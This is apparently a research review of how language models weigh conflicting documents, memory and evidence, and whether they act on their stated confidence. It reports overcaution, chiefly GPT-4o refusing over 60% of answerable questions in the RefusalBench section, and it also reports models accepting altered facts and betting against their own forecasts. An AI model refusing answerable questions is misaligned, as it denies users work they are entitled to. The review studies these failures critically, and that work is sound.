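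Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list exceptions. Two documents support the claim that everyone should get vaccinated and two contradict it, so it counts as conflicted and its fraction is 0.5. The claim that most people should get vaccinated, except those with certain allergies, has a fraction of 0 because all four documents support part of it and partial support counts as support.

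The researchers then gave three models contradictory web pages on 100 contested topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One prompt didn't mention disagreement. Another told the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and hedge. The most detailed one also told it to attribute information to its sources and avoid definitive claims unless those sources agreed. The table gives the share of claims in conflict.

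| Model | No guidance | Brief guidance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The instructions hardly helped, and the detailed rules made Qwen3 worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring may be one reason the detailed rules did no better. It splits each report into single claims, so a report that fairly attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B becomes two one-sided statements that other documents contradict.

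ConflictScore also fails to penalize vagueness. A report made only of remarks that every document supports, such as that the topic is complex and has attracted much research, would score a perfect 0, but the reader would learn nothing from it. The score can catch overconfident claims, but training a model to minimize it might produce empty hedges.

ConflictScore was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four models answered using search results, received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found, and answered again. Accuracy rose for all four, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved the most, from 84.9% to 89.0%. With a prompt that only asked it to pay attention to the evidence, that model reached 86.8%. On questions where ConflictScore had found a conflict, the model's second attempt corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its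 171 right answers wrong.

However, ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so its feedback can make a correct answer wrong. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer given on several official-looking pages.

### Declining when the documents do support an answer

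Most of the evidence on the opposite fault comes from refusals, because they are easier to count than vague answers. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer from a document and damaged the material in six ways, such as adding a contradiction or an ambiguity. Each kind of damage came in three strengths. A competent reader could resolve the mildest and should still answer, but should refuse when the damage was stronger. Since the models had answered the undamaged questions correctly, any new failure came from the damage.

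GPT-4o refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. It answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only dangerous overconfidence. When giving its reason, it named the right kind of defect only about 54% of the time. It seems to have detected that something was wrong without determining whether the problem mattered.

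A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the prompt gave them a list of refusal codes, which may have encouraged refusals. But Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably improved results, so the problem may persist as models get more capable.

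Detecting vague answers requires a different test. Mishra and colleagues use one measure for questions with a single correct conclusion. A response gets credit only if it adopts that conclusion as its own; quoting it or attributing it to a source doesn't count. An answer that only lists what each page contains would do well on attribution but fail this measure.

The same researchers trained four open models to write down a judgment of each document and the type of conflict before answering. Untrained models scored at most 0.429 on refusals, and trained ones scored at least 0.826. The score is F1, which penalizes both needless and missed refusals, so the models could not have gained this much just by refusing more often. With the shortest prompt, models trained on the answers alone did worse on every measure, which suggests that the written judgments helped.

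### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Early experiments found that models too readily accept the information in documents. In *ClashEval*, a test of six models including GPT-4o, researchers altered facts in documents, and the models replaced their own correct answers with the altered ones over 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered fact was wildly implausible or when they were confident in their original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that models readily accept a coherent document that contradicts their memory, but favour documents that agree with their memory when given both kinds.

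Developers have tried to fix this with a rule. Some methods tell the model to follow the document, and others have it rely mainly on memory. Pham Van and Tran argue, with a short proof, that any rule fixed in advance will fail in some cases.

Let *π* be the share of cases in which the document's answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns nothing, so the decision threshold is 50%. A fixed rule has some average score *S*(1) when the document is right and another, *S*(0), when it is wrong. Its overall score is

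*π* *S*(1) + (1 − *π*) *S*(0),

which is a straight line in *π*. This assumes that one set of cases differs from another only in how often the documents are right, and not in, say, how plausible the wrong ones look.

Suppose a model's memory is right 60% of the time, whether or not the document is right, and the two never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the average score for each of three rules.

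| Rule | Documents right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the document | −0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Follow memory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Answer only if they agree | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Following memory is best when the documents are right less than a third of the time, and following the document is best when they are right more than about 71% of the time. In between, the model should answer only when the two agree. The best attainable score is always on the highest line, so it forms a convex curve that stays level at first, then climbs, then climbs more steeply as *π* rises. No single strategy achieves that score at every *π*.

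Fixed rules can still work in some settings. A company whose documents are right 90% to 95% of the time could follow them and lose nothing in this example. Problems arise when a developer chooses a rule for one collection of documents and uses it on another.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

A method called AdaCAD instead adapts to each case. It computes the model's probabilities for the next word twice, with and without the document, and measures how much they differ. The more they differ, the more strongly it shifts the answer towards the document.

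The flaw is that the measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is symmetric. It is the same whether the document favors Lyon and the model's memory favors Paris, or the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right rather than the model are the odds before seeing the gap, multiplied by how much likelier that gap is if the document is right than if the model is. If large gaps are equally common whichever source is right, that multiplier is 1, so a large gap reveals a conflict but doesn't help show which source is right.

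Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that large gaps are equally common in both cases, so this needed testing. Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question comes with four versions of the supporting facts: the correct facts, the correct facts with a necessary one missing, a version with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and a version with both answers. The model's unaided answer is the same across all four versions, so any change in its response comes from the supplied facts.

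When the facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.375 in cases where the model could answer correctly unaided and 0.367 where it couldn't, a difference well within chance. In 267 cases where the facts were wrong but the model knew the answer, it answered incorrectly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt to weigh both sources. When the facts were correct, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

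The plain reader was right in only 12.0% of those 267 cases, so it must have declined to answer in about 68% of them. AdaCAD mostly turned these abstentions into mistakes. Abstaining was better under this scoring, but it was still a failure, because the plain reader could have answered all 267 questions from memory.

None of the 13 existing methods the researchers tested did well with both correct and wrong facts. Each method's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the larger model, Qwen3.5 35B, the methods that followed the document or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 on correct facts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones.

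### An answer in two voices

Pham Van and Tran propose a system that keeps both answers for as long as possible. Before answering, the model writes short notes on the question from its stored knowledge, each of which confirms, contradicts or adds to a supplied fact. It does this six times because guesses tend to vary more between attempts than stored knowledge does. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and the system turns the estimate into a phrase such as "I believe".

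The model then gives the answer that the supplied information supports, followed by the answer that its own knowledge supports, with suitable hedges. This lets a reader see the conflict and both sides of it.

When the user needs one answer, a separate program called the selector estimates the probability that each candidate is right. Its designers trained it on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, so it has to adjust when that share differs. The user supplies *π*, and the selector shifts its probabilities for answers from the document:

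log-odds at *π* = log-odds at 25% + log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) − log(0.25/0.75).

If the selector gives the document's answer a 40% chance and the user expects half of the documents to be right, the odds triple from 2:3 to 2:1. The probability rises to 67%, and the system answers instead of abstaining.

With *π* set to its true value of 25%, this system scored 45.3 on GRACE with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. Most of the gain came from cases where the facts were wrong or incomplete. When Qwen was given wrong facts on questions it could answer unaided, writing notes first raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 67.0%. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the facts were correct, as the theory predicts.

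Two details of the design fit poorly with its aims. First, the stated confidence differs from the estimated probability. Because the reward for a useful true note is twice the penalty for a false one, a useful note with a 50% chance of being true gets the wording for 67%, and that wording can pass into the answer. A Brier score would have rewarded stating the estimated probability. Second, the prompt for the two-voiced answer includes the claim that "the retrieved facts are usually right", which is the kind of fixed assumption the paper argues against. The selector can correct for this afterwards, but a user who reads only the two-voiced answer doesn't get that correction.

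The largest weakness is that someone must supply *π*. In the main experiments the researchers knew it because they had created the wrong facts themselves. A company would have to check a sample of its documents by hand, and the share may differ between topics or change over time. A rough figure may be enough, though. In the example above, if the documents are right anywhere between 40% and 70% of the time, the model should answer only when they agree with its memory.

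The probabilities also have to stay accurate on new material. The researchers registered their predictions and then ran the finished system on the documents from *ClashEval*, 89% of which contained an altered fact. With Llama, the system beat the plain reader by 11 points but scored −29.1, much worse than the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining. The selector gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% of them were right. Keeping the model's own answer under consideration helps only if the model knows something about the subject. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's own knowledge was poor, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4.

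### Reassuring patients with low blood pressure

Conflicting evidence in medicine often comes from within a single patient. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIMIC-DOS, a set of 1,000 such cases from an American hospital's intensive-care records. Over the previous hour, each patient had reported no pain and was calm or only lightly sedated, but had spent more than five minutes with dangerously low blood pressure. The models had to predict whether the patient's organs would get measurably worse within 12 hours, which happened in half of the cases.

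When given all the data at once, each model leaned heavily towards one answer. The open model gpt-oss-120b correctly identified 19.8% of the patients who got worse and 83.4% of those who didn't. For LLaDA2.1-Flash, the rates were 93.9% and 6.9%. Each model's two rates average close to 50%, about what random guessing would score. The models reached opposite conclusions from the same records, which suggests that their answers depended mostly on a general tendency to say yes or no. Having three models vote or debate didn't help.

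CARE, the researchers' own system, uses GPT-5 to write a scale of patient states and guidance for moving between them. A local model then places the patient on the scale, requests more measurements and revises the placement. With gpt-oss-120b as the local model, CARE caught 52.2% and cleared 57.0%, the only set-up above 50% on both. The average is only 54.6%, and CARE was again no better than chance with the two other local models.

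A balanced result may not be useful. Among all the eligible records, about 8.7% of patients got worse, not half. If the error rates stayed the same at that frequency, about one in ten of the patients whom either CARE or gpt-oss-120b on its own flagged would get worse, barely more than the base rate. If these measurements don't determine what happens next, which is possible, a sensible answer is a probability and a plan to measure again soon, but the task accepted only yes or no.

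Forcing an answer can also lead a model to confuse how bad a mistake would be with how likely a diagnosis is. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), another benchmark of contradictory clinical evidence, includes an answer diagnosing a patient with a sleep disorder because nothing in the record rules it out and because it is important "to avoid underdiagnosis". The danger of missing a disease doesn't make the disease more likely, and a doctor who reads that diagnosis in the notes will take it as a finding.

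## Do models hold rival hypotheses internally, and do they weigh new evidence correctly?

A model that names one diagnosis may still have given weight to another. Each time it predicts a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. After "The most likely diagnosis is", it might put 70% on "appendicitis" and most of the rest on "kidney". The software then either picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities or takes the most probable one. A doctor who reads "appendicitis" can't tell whether the model gave it 70% or 99%.

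When a developer publishes a model, researchers can directly read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, gave open models of the time an unfinished text about a fair die, ending just before the number it landed on. Models whose answers gave each face a one-in-six chance still put far too much probability on 1 when completing the sentence. The researchers call this second set of probabilities the model's "revealed belief", but that term is probably too strong. People who make up a die roll don't choose evenly either, so a model that predicts text well might favour some numbers without predicting that real dice would. Word probabilities are also hard to interpret for diagnoses, because "kidney stone" and "renal colic" can be two ways of stating one hypothesis.

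### Reading hypotheses from activations

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. The open model Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per word. To find out whether the activations carry some piece of information, researchers fit a probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate that information. They then test the probe on activations it wasn't fitted to.

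Researchers can check a probe for beliefs only if they know what the correct belief is, so much of this work uses invented sequences. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that repeats three steps: print 0, print 1, print a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown step and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" has two equally likely hypotheses left, that the next step is "print 0" or that it is "print 1". Both readers should give 0 a 50% chance. The first reader's uncertainty is aleatoric, because they know where the source is in its cycle and the next digit is random. The second reader's is epistemic, because they don't know where the source is in its cycle and will learn it from the next digit.

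A belief state is the set of probabilities a reader assigns to the possible positions of the source. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sources like this one and could read the belief states from their activations. One source had 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many implied the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-digit predictions explained only 31%. Training a network to predict the next word can therefore teach it to track hypotheses that don't affect that prediction.

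*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in six ordinary open models, which read 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden sources. Probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct belief states, and almost none when the researchers shuffled those states. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that carried the belief, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. This did not happen when they inserted a random one.

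This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose sources that the models predicted well and fitted their main probes only after 15,000 letters. They also couldn't establish whether information not needed to predict the next letter affected later predictions. Nobody can compute the exact belief state for a patient's notes, so the same test can't be used for a diagnosis.

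### A verdict on conflicting sources

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, looked for conflicting evidence in ordinary sentences. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle layer's activations make a model more likely to say. In Qwen3.5-4B, they separately measured the weight on supporting words such as "true", refuting words such as "false", and hedges such as "maybe", so support and refutation could both be strong.

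In the first experiment, the prompt had an authoritative source assert a true fact and a weaker source deny it, then ended with "Therefore, the claim that ... is". Within the model, refutation words had thousands of times more weight than they did for plain statements of fact. That weight fell towards the final layer, as if the model had computed a judgment and then suppressed it. In other prompts, where a user stated a false belief, hedging words dominated.

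None of these three findings held up in its original form. Refutation words still rose at least 250-fold when the researchers kept the wording but had the second source agree, so most of the surge came from a sentence that makes the word "true" or "false" likely. Hedging was just as strong for true beliefs as for false ones. When the researchers let the model continue the text, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases rather than withholding one.

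The ratio of refutation to support did hold up. In most of the layers analysed, refutation words had roughly 20 to 50 times the weight of support words when the sources conflicted, and a small fraction of the weight of support words when the sources agreed. Treating a ratio above 1 as conflict and below 1 as agreement correctly identified 18 of 20 conflicting cases and 17 of 20 agreeing ones.

At 20 to 1, the model seems to have more or less settled on "false" rather than kept both hypotheses open, although the claim was true and the better source supported it. It seems to have put too much weight on the source it read last. The ratio may also partly reflect the wording of the denial, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the activations would change the answer.

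### When a readable hypothesis goes unused

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons for caution when a probe finds a second hypothesis. The probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the hypothesis, it may be flexible enough to fit noise, or the model's later layers may never use the information.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example of information that a model encodes but does not use. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, how far apart brackets were in the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the first two from the activations had almost no effect on the model's task performance, but blocking its access to the third made performance collapse.

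Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing probe-only features changed 6% and removing random ones changed 1%. The shared features' larger effect is partly built in, since the researchers chose them for their influence on the answer. It is more telling that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones, yet changed fewer answers.

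Training can also make a model's decisions less sensitive to a distinction that the model still represents. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task in which only one variable affected the reward. After training on example answers, the part of the other variable that helps predict the next word was 98% as readable from the activations as before, but decisions responded to that variable only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model earned the same reward and left the response intact. Reading the activations would hardly have distinguished the two models. The results may differ for rival diagnoses, since they often affect whether an answer is right, while the variable that lost influence here never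 affected the reward.

For the patient with the fever, a convincing test would be to weaken the representation of the kidney stone hypothesis in the model's activations and see whether the model still recommended the scan.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Behavioural evidence also suggests that strong models give some probability to both answers to a question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asked each model 16 differently framed questions about the same case, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the strongest models, this inferred belief ordered pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. With only two possibilities, a belief of 0.7 in one leaves 0.3 for the other. But all 16 questions concerned the same evidence,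 so the experiment doesn't show how the models respond to new evidence.

How far new evidence should move a belief depends on how much evidence the belief is already based on. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads 4 times in 8 tosses, and another has seen 32 heads in 64. If both started with no view about the coin, each should predict heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses, which is 50% for both. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first should move to 65% and the second only to 55%.

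Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, a separate study with the same lead author, call the current prediction a belief's content. Its weight is the number of new observations that the belief is worth. To measure weight, they showed models old evidence with a share *π* of heads, added *m* new tosses with a share *κ* of heads, and fitted

prediction = *c* + *aπ* + *Sκ*.

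The weight is *m* × *a*/*S*, which measures the influence of the old evidence relative to the new. For an ideal observer who has already seen *n* tosses, *a* is *n*/(*n* + *m* + 2) and *S* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 2), so the weight is exactly *n*.

The researchers gave nine open models the same 64 tosses, either written out one by one or as a count of heads and tails, which should make no difference. They then added 16 new tosses and had the models answer questions without writing out any reasoning first. One question asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and another asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. The table shows the measured weight of the first 64 tosses for four of the models, which should be 64 in every case.

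| Model | Next 100 tosses, written out | Next 100 tosses, counts | Next toss, written out | Next toss, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. A count of 64 tosses should have weighed eight times as much as a count of 8. In the three smallest models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, it weighed at most 3.5 times as much, and sometimes less. Qwen3.8-27B exaggerated the difference, giving the larger count 15 times the weight.

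A simpler comparison used only cases in which counts and written-out tosses had led to nearly the same estimate. After the same 16 further tosses, four of six models changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much if they had earlier read counts, one changed its estimate 2.5 times as much if it had earlier read written-out tosses, and one changed its estimate equally in both cases. Layout also affected Llama 3.1 8B, which changed its prediction when new tosses were on their own line but not when the same tosses were added to the end of the old line.

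Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running total and make a new estimate from the text each time. One of their experiments gives this some support. They directly changed the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models to shift their predictions towards what a record with more heads would produce. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the shift, while a neutral passage about a library left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, though, the shift persisted after new evidence about as much as a belief based on real tosses did.

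Written reasoning mostly solved the problem. When three models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses were written out or given as counts, although a miscount carried through to the answer. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave counts only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave written-out tosses.

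The coding agent puts the probability of cause A at 70%. By the coin formula, that figure could come from seeing cause A in 6 of 8 similar bugs or in 69 of 98. If the next two bugs both have cause B, the probability falls to 58% in the first case and 69% in the second. When a wrong patch loses 0.2, patching for A is better than testing only if the probability of A is above two thirds, so the agent should now run the test in the first case and still patch in the second. If it records only "cause A, 70%", it can't tell which case it is in. It should also record the counts and use them to recalculate the probability when new evidence arrives.

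### Misleading, irrelevant and persuasive evidence

Unlike coin tosses, most pieces of evidence differ in relevance and reliability. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, questions with different kinds of supporting passage. These are GPT-4o's results on science questions.

| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
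| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct, with half of it also contradicted | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Misleading | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Unrelated | 86.1% | 70.0% |

An unrelated passage lowered GPT-4o's confidence by about six points, though it should have had no effect. A misleading passage lowered it slightly less. When a passage contained conflicting evidence, confidence stayed almost as high as with the correct evidence alone. Accuracy hardly fell, so the model may have resolved the conflict sensibly.

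The most worrying result came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on maths problems, where misleading explanations raised its stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. That is very poor calibration, but it doesn't prove that the model updated in the wrong direction, because the confidence applies to whichever answer the model gives, and a misleading explanation can change that answer. A proper test of updating would measure the model's confidence in the same hypothesis before and after the evidence.

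In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then rate them again after reading a counterclaim. The researchers attributed the counterclaim to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and varied the quality of the study behind it. Ratings of overstated claims changed more than ratings of clearly false claims, which barely changed.

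For two open models, the researchers also measured internal uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over the seven ratings. In Qwen3.5-9B, the size of the rating change correlated with the gap between stated and internal confidence (0.18). In Llama 3.3 70B, it correlated with how much the spread changed (0.19), which may be partly automatic, because a model that changes its rating has also changed its probabilities. Each measure explains less than 4% of the variation, and neither correlated significantly in the other model, so internal uncertainty measured this way is a poor predictor of whether a model will change its rating.

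A speaker can also have evidence on both sides and report only one. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models what a fictional character, Robin, might say in various situations. In one kind of case, inspections show that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks dangerous and Robin believes it isn't safe. Nearly all the models accepted that Robin could say it was unsafe. Most ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", the only option that conveys both sides. But when given that sentence and asked who might have said it, many of the same models chose someone in Robin's position.

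The researchers didn't test how models report their own mixed evidence. If a model followed the rule it applied to Robin, it would state the hypothesis it favoured and leave out the evidence against it. A user then couldn't tell whether the model had considered that evidence or missed it.

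## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model may give sensible probabilities for two conflicting hypotheses, but an agent benefits only if it acts on them. One way to check is to ask a model how likely an event is and then offer it a bet on that event.

### Bets against the forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They used seven models from 2024 and 2025, which are old by now, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model gave its confidence that an event would happen, then saw the market's probability and chose how much to bet and on which side. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time in any set-up, and in many set-ups the GPT models bet on the other side most of the time.

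Six of the seven models always chose the right side of a simpler bet, in which a market put the chance of heads for a fair coin at 25% or 75%. But this test may have missed an easy mistake, which is to bet on whichever outcome seems more likely, regardless of the market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, a dollar bet on the event returns 75 cents on average, and a dollar bet against it returns two dollars. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though it thinks the event will probably happen. Betting on a fair coin doesn't test for this mistake because neither side is more likely.

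The models seem to follow some fixed habit, since they mostly bet in the same direction when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing money to maximizing its logarithm, which calls for smaller bets. The market price may also have influenced them. A forecaster who gives weight to that price would move towards 80% on seeing it, and then have less reason to bet either way. However, the prompt told the models to bet in line with their beliefs.

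The same models were somewhat better at acting on their confidence when they answered trivia questions with a search tool. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at defending confident answers and giving up doubtful ones, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models. Across the experiments, better calibration hardly predicted more consistent behaviour (an average rank correlation of 0.17), though seven models are too few to measure this well.

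### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Bets on real events leave some doubt about what the model believed when it chose. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions instead. Ten models, all from 2025, gave an answer and a confidence in the same response. The prompt said that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *L* points and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. The researchers varied *L* from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%.

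The models answered nearly everything at every penalty, when they should have declined more often as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, but that was correct, because a penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about whether to answer with a simple rule that abstained when the stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for penalties of 10 and above. At these penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Scores are average points divided by 1 + *L*, so a model that answers every question wrongly scores close to −1.

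| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76.1% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano improved the most of the ten models, but mostly by abstaining. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule. GPT-5-nano's confidence helped by correctly indicating that it should almost never answer.

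Qwen3-Next had a different problem. Its stated confidence was far too high, so it lost heavily even though answering was close to the right choice given that confidence. When it broke the rule, its confidence was usually only a little below the threshold. Correcting the model's stated probabilities would help more than making it act on them.

The rule made less difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models knew more of the answers. Averaged over all penalties, it raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.156 to 0.264 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386. These scores are above zero, so the stated confidence helped pick out questions worth answering.

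One objection is that the prompt told models to "provide your best answer" and state their confidence. A model that answers with 51% confidence has arguably obeyed, and a reader who knows the penalty can ignore the answer. A second prompt told models to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, and their behaviour barely changed. This weakens the objection, though the second prompt still asked for a best answer. The models also had to work out the threshold themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would follow one they were given. A developer can apply the rule from outside, as here, or reward models for following it in training.

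### Confidence that predicts the decision

These results seem to conflict with Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will keep its answer than of whether the answer is right. If confidence and action are so closely linked, it is odd that the models in the penalty experiment did not act on the doubts they stated.

In Kumaran's study, models first answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that they could later withdraw the answer. In a separate step, they saw the answer again and chose whether to keep it, showing it to a user, or withdraw it. The study measured how well confidence predicted this decision by how often a kept answer had higher confidence than a withdrawn one, where guessing would score 0.5. It measured how well confidence predicted correctness in the same way, by comparing right and wrong answers. Across 46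 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, the score averaged 0.16 higher for decisions than for correctness. Calibrated probabilities taken from the model's choice of answer word showed no such difference.

Part of this gap could be automatic. If a model withdraws every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, even if that confidence reflects only a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the word probabilities could account for. In four models that didn't reason before answering, what remained still predicted decisions (a median of 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence includes some readiness to commit that has little to do with the evidence, provided the word probabilities capture most of the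 model's information about whether it is right. That assumption is less secure for reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than the word probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also trained a probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after it had answered, before it was told that it could abstain. The probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with a score of 0.94, but its score for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. Altering the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, so the link between the activations and abstention is at least partly causal.

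The two studies can be reconciled if models use a cut-off that doesn't depend on the penalty. Suppose a model withdraws every answer that it thinks has less than a 30% chance of being right. Its confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it withdraws, which is an extreme version of Kumaran's result. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 point to 9, the correct threshold rises from 50% to 90%. A model that keeps using 30% will answer many questions it should decline, as Wang and colleagues found.

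This is probably most of the explanation, but the cut-off can't be completely fixed. Kumaran's main prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and models abstained less often when a neutral prompt omitted this warning. The warning gave no penalty, but it did suggest that more of the answers might be wrong. Models may also abstain more readily when reconsidering a finished answer than when they have just been asked for their best attempt. Adding numerical penalties to Kumaran's second step would test both possibilities.

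*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports more favourable results. Models chose whether to accept contracts that could make or lose them money, and their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. But the analysis inferred each model's attitude to money from its choices and checked only that the model preferred more money to less, so a very cautious or very reckless model could pass. The exam experiment is stricter because it fixes what each outcome is worth, and a model might do well on one test and badly on the other.

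### Testing beliefs without knowing preferences

A developer often doesn't know how a model weighs one kind of mistake against another. If a model gives a disease a 30% chance and still diagnoses it, it may be treating a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. The two tests that Yamin and colleagues apply to stated probabilities allow for almost any such trade-off.

The first requires that decisions reveal nothing about who is ill beyond what the stated probability conveys. With *θ* equal to 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not, *p* the stated probability and *a* the decision, this means

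Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(*θ* = 1 | *p*).

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 100 patients, of whom 45 are ill, and rules it out in the other 100, of whom 15 are ill. The 30% is right on average, but the model's decisions reflect a difference in risk between the two groups that its stated probabilities leave out.

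The second test is that decisions should move towards actions better suited to illness as *p* rises. If a set of decisions passes both tests, some nearly rational agent could hold the stated beliefs and act the same way. This agent may have random lapses and a pull towards a default action, but its preferences can depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, any behaviour could count as rational, since an agent might, for example, prefer to diagnose people over 50.

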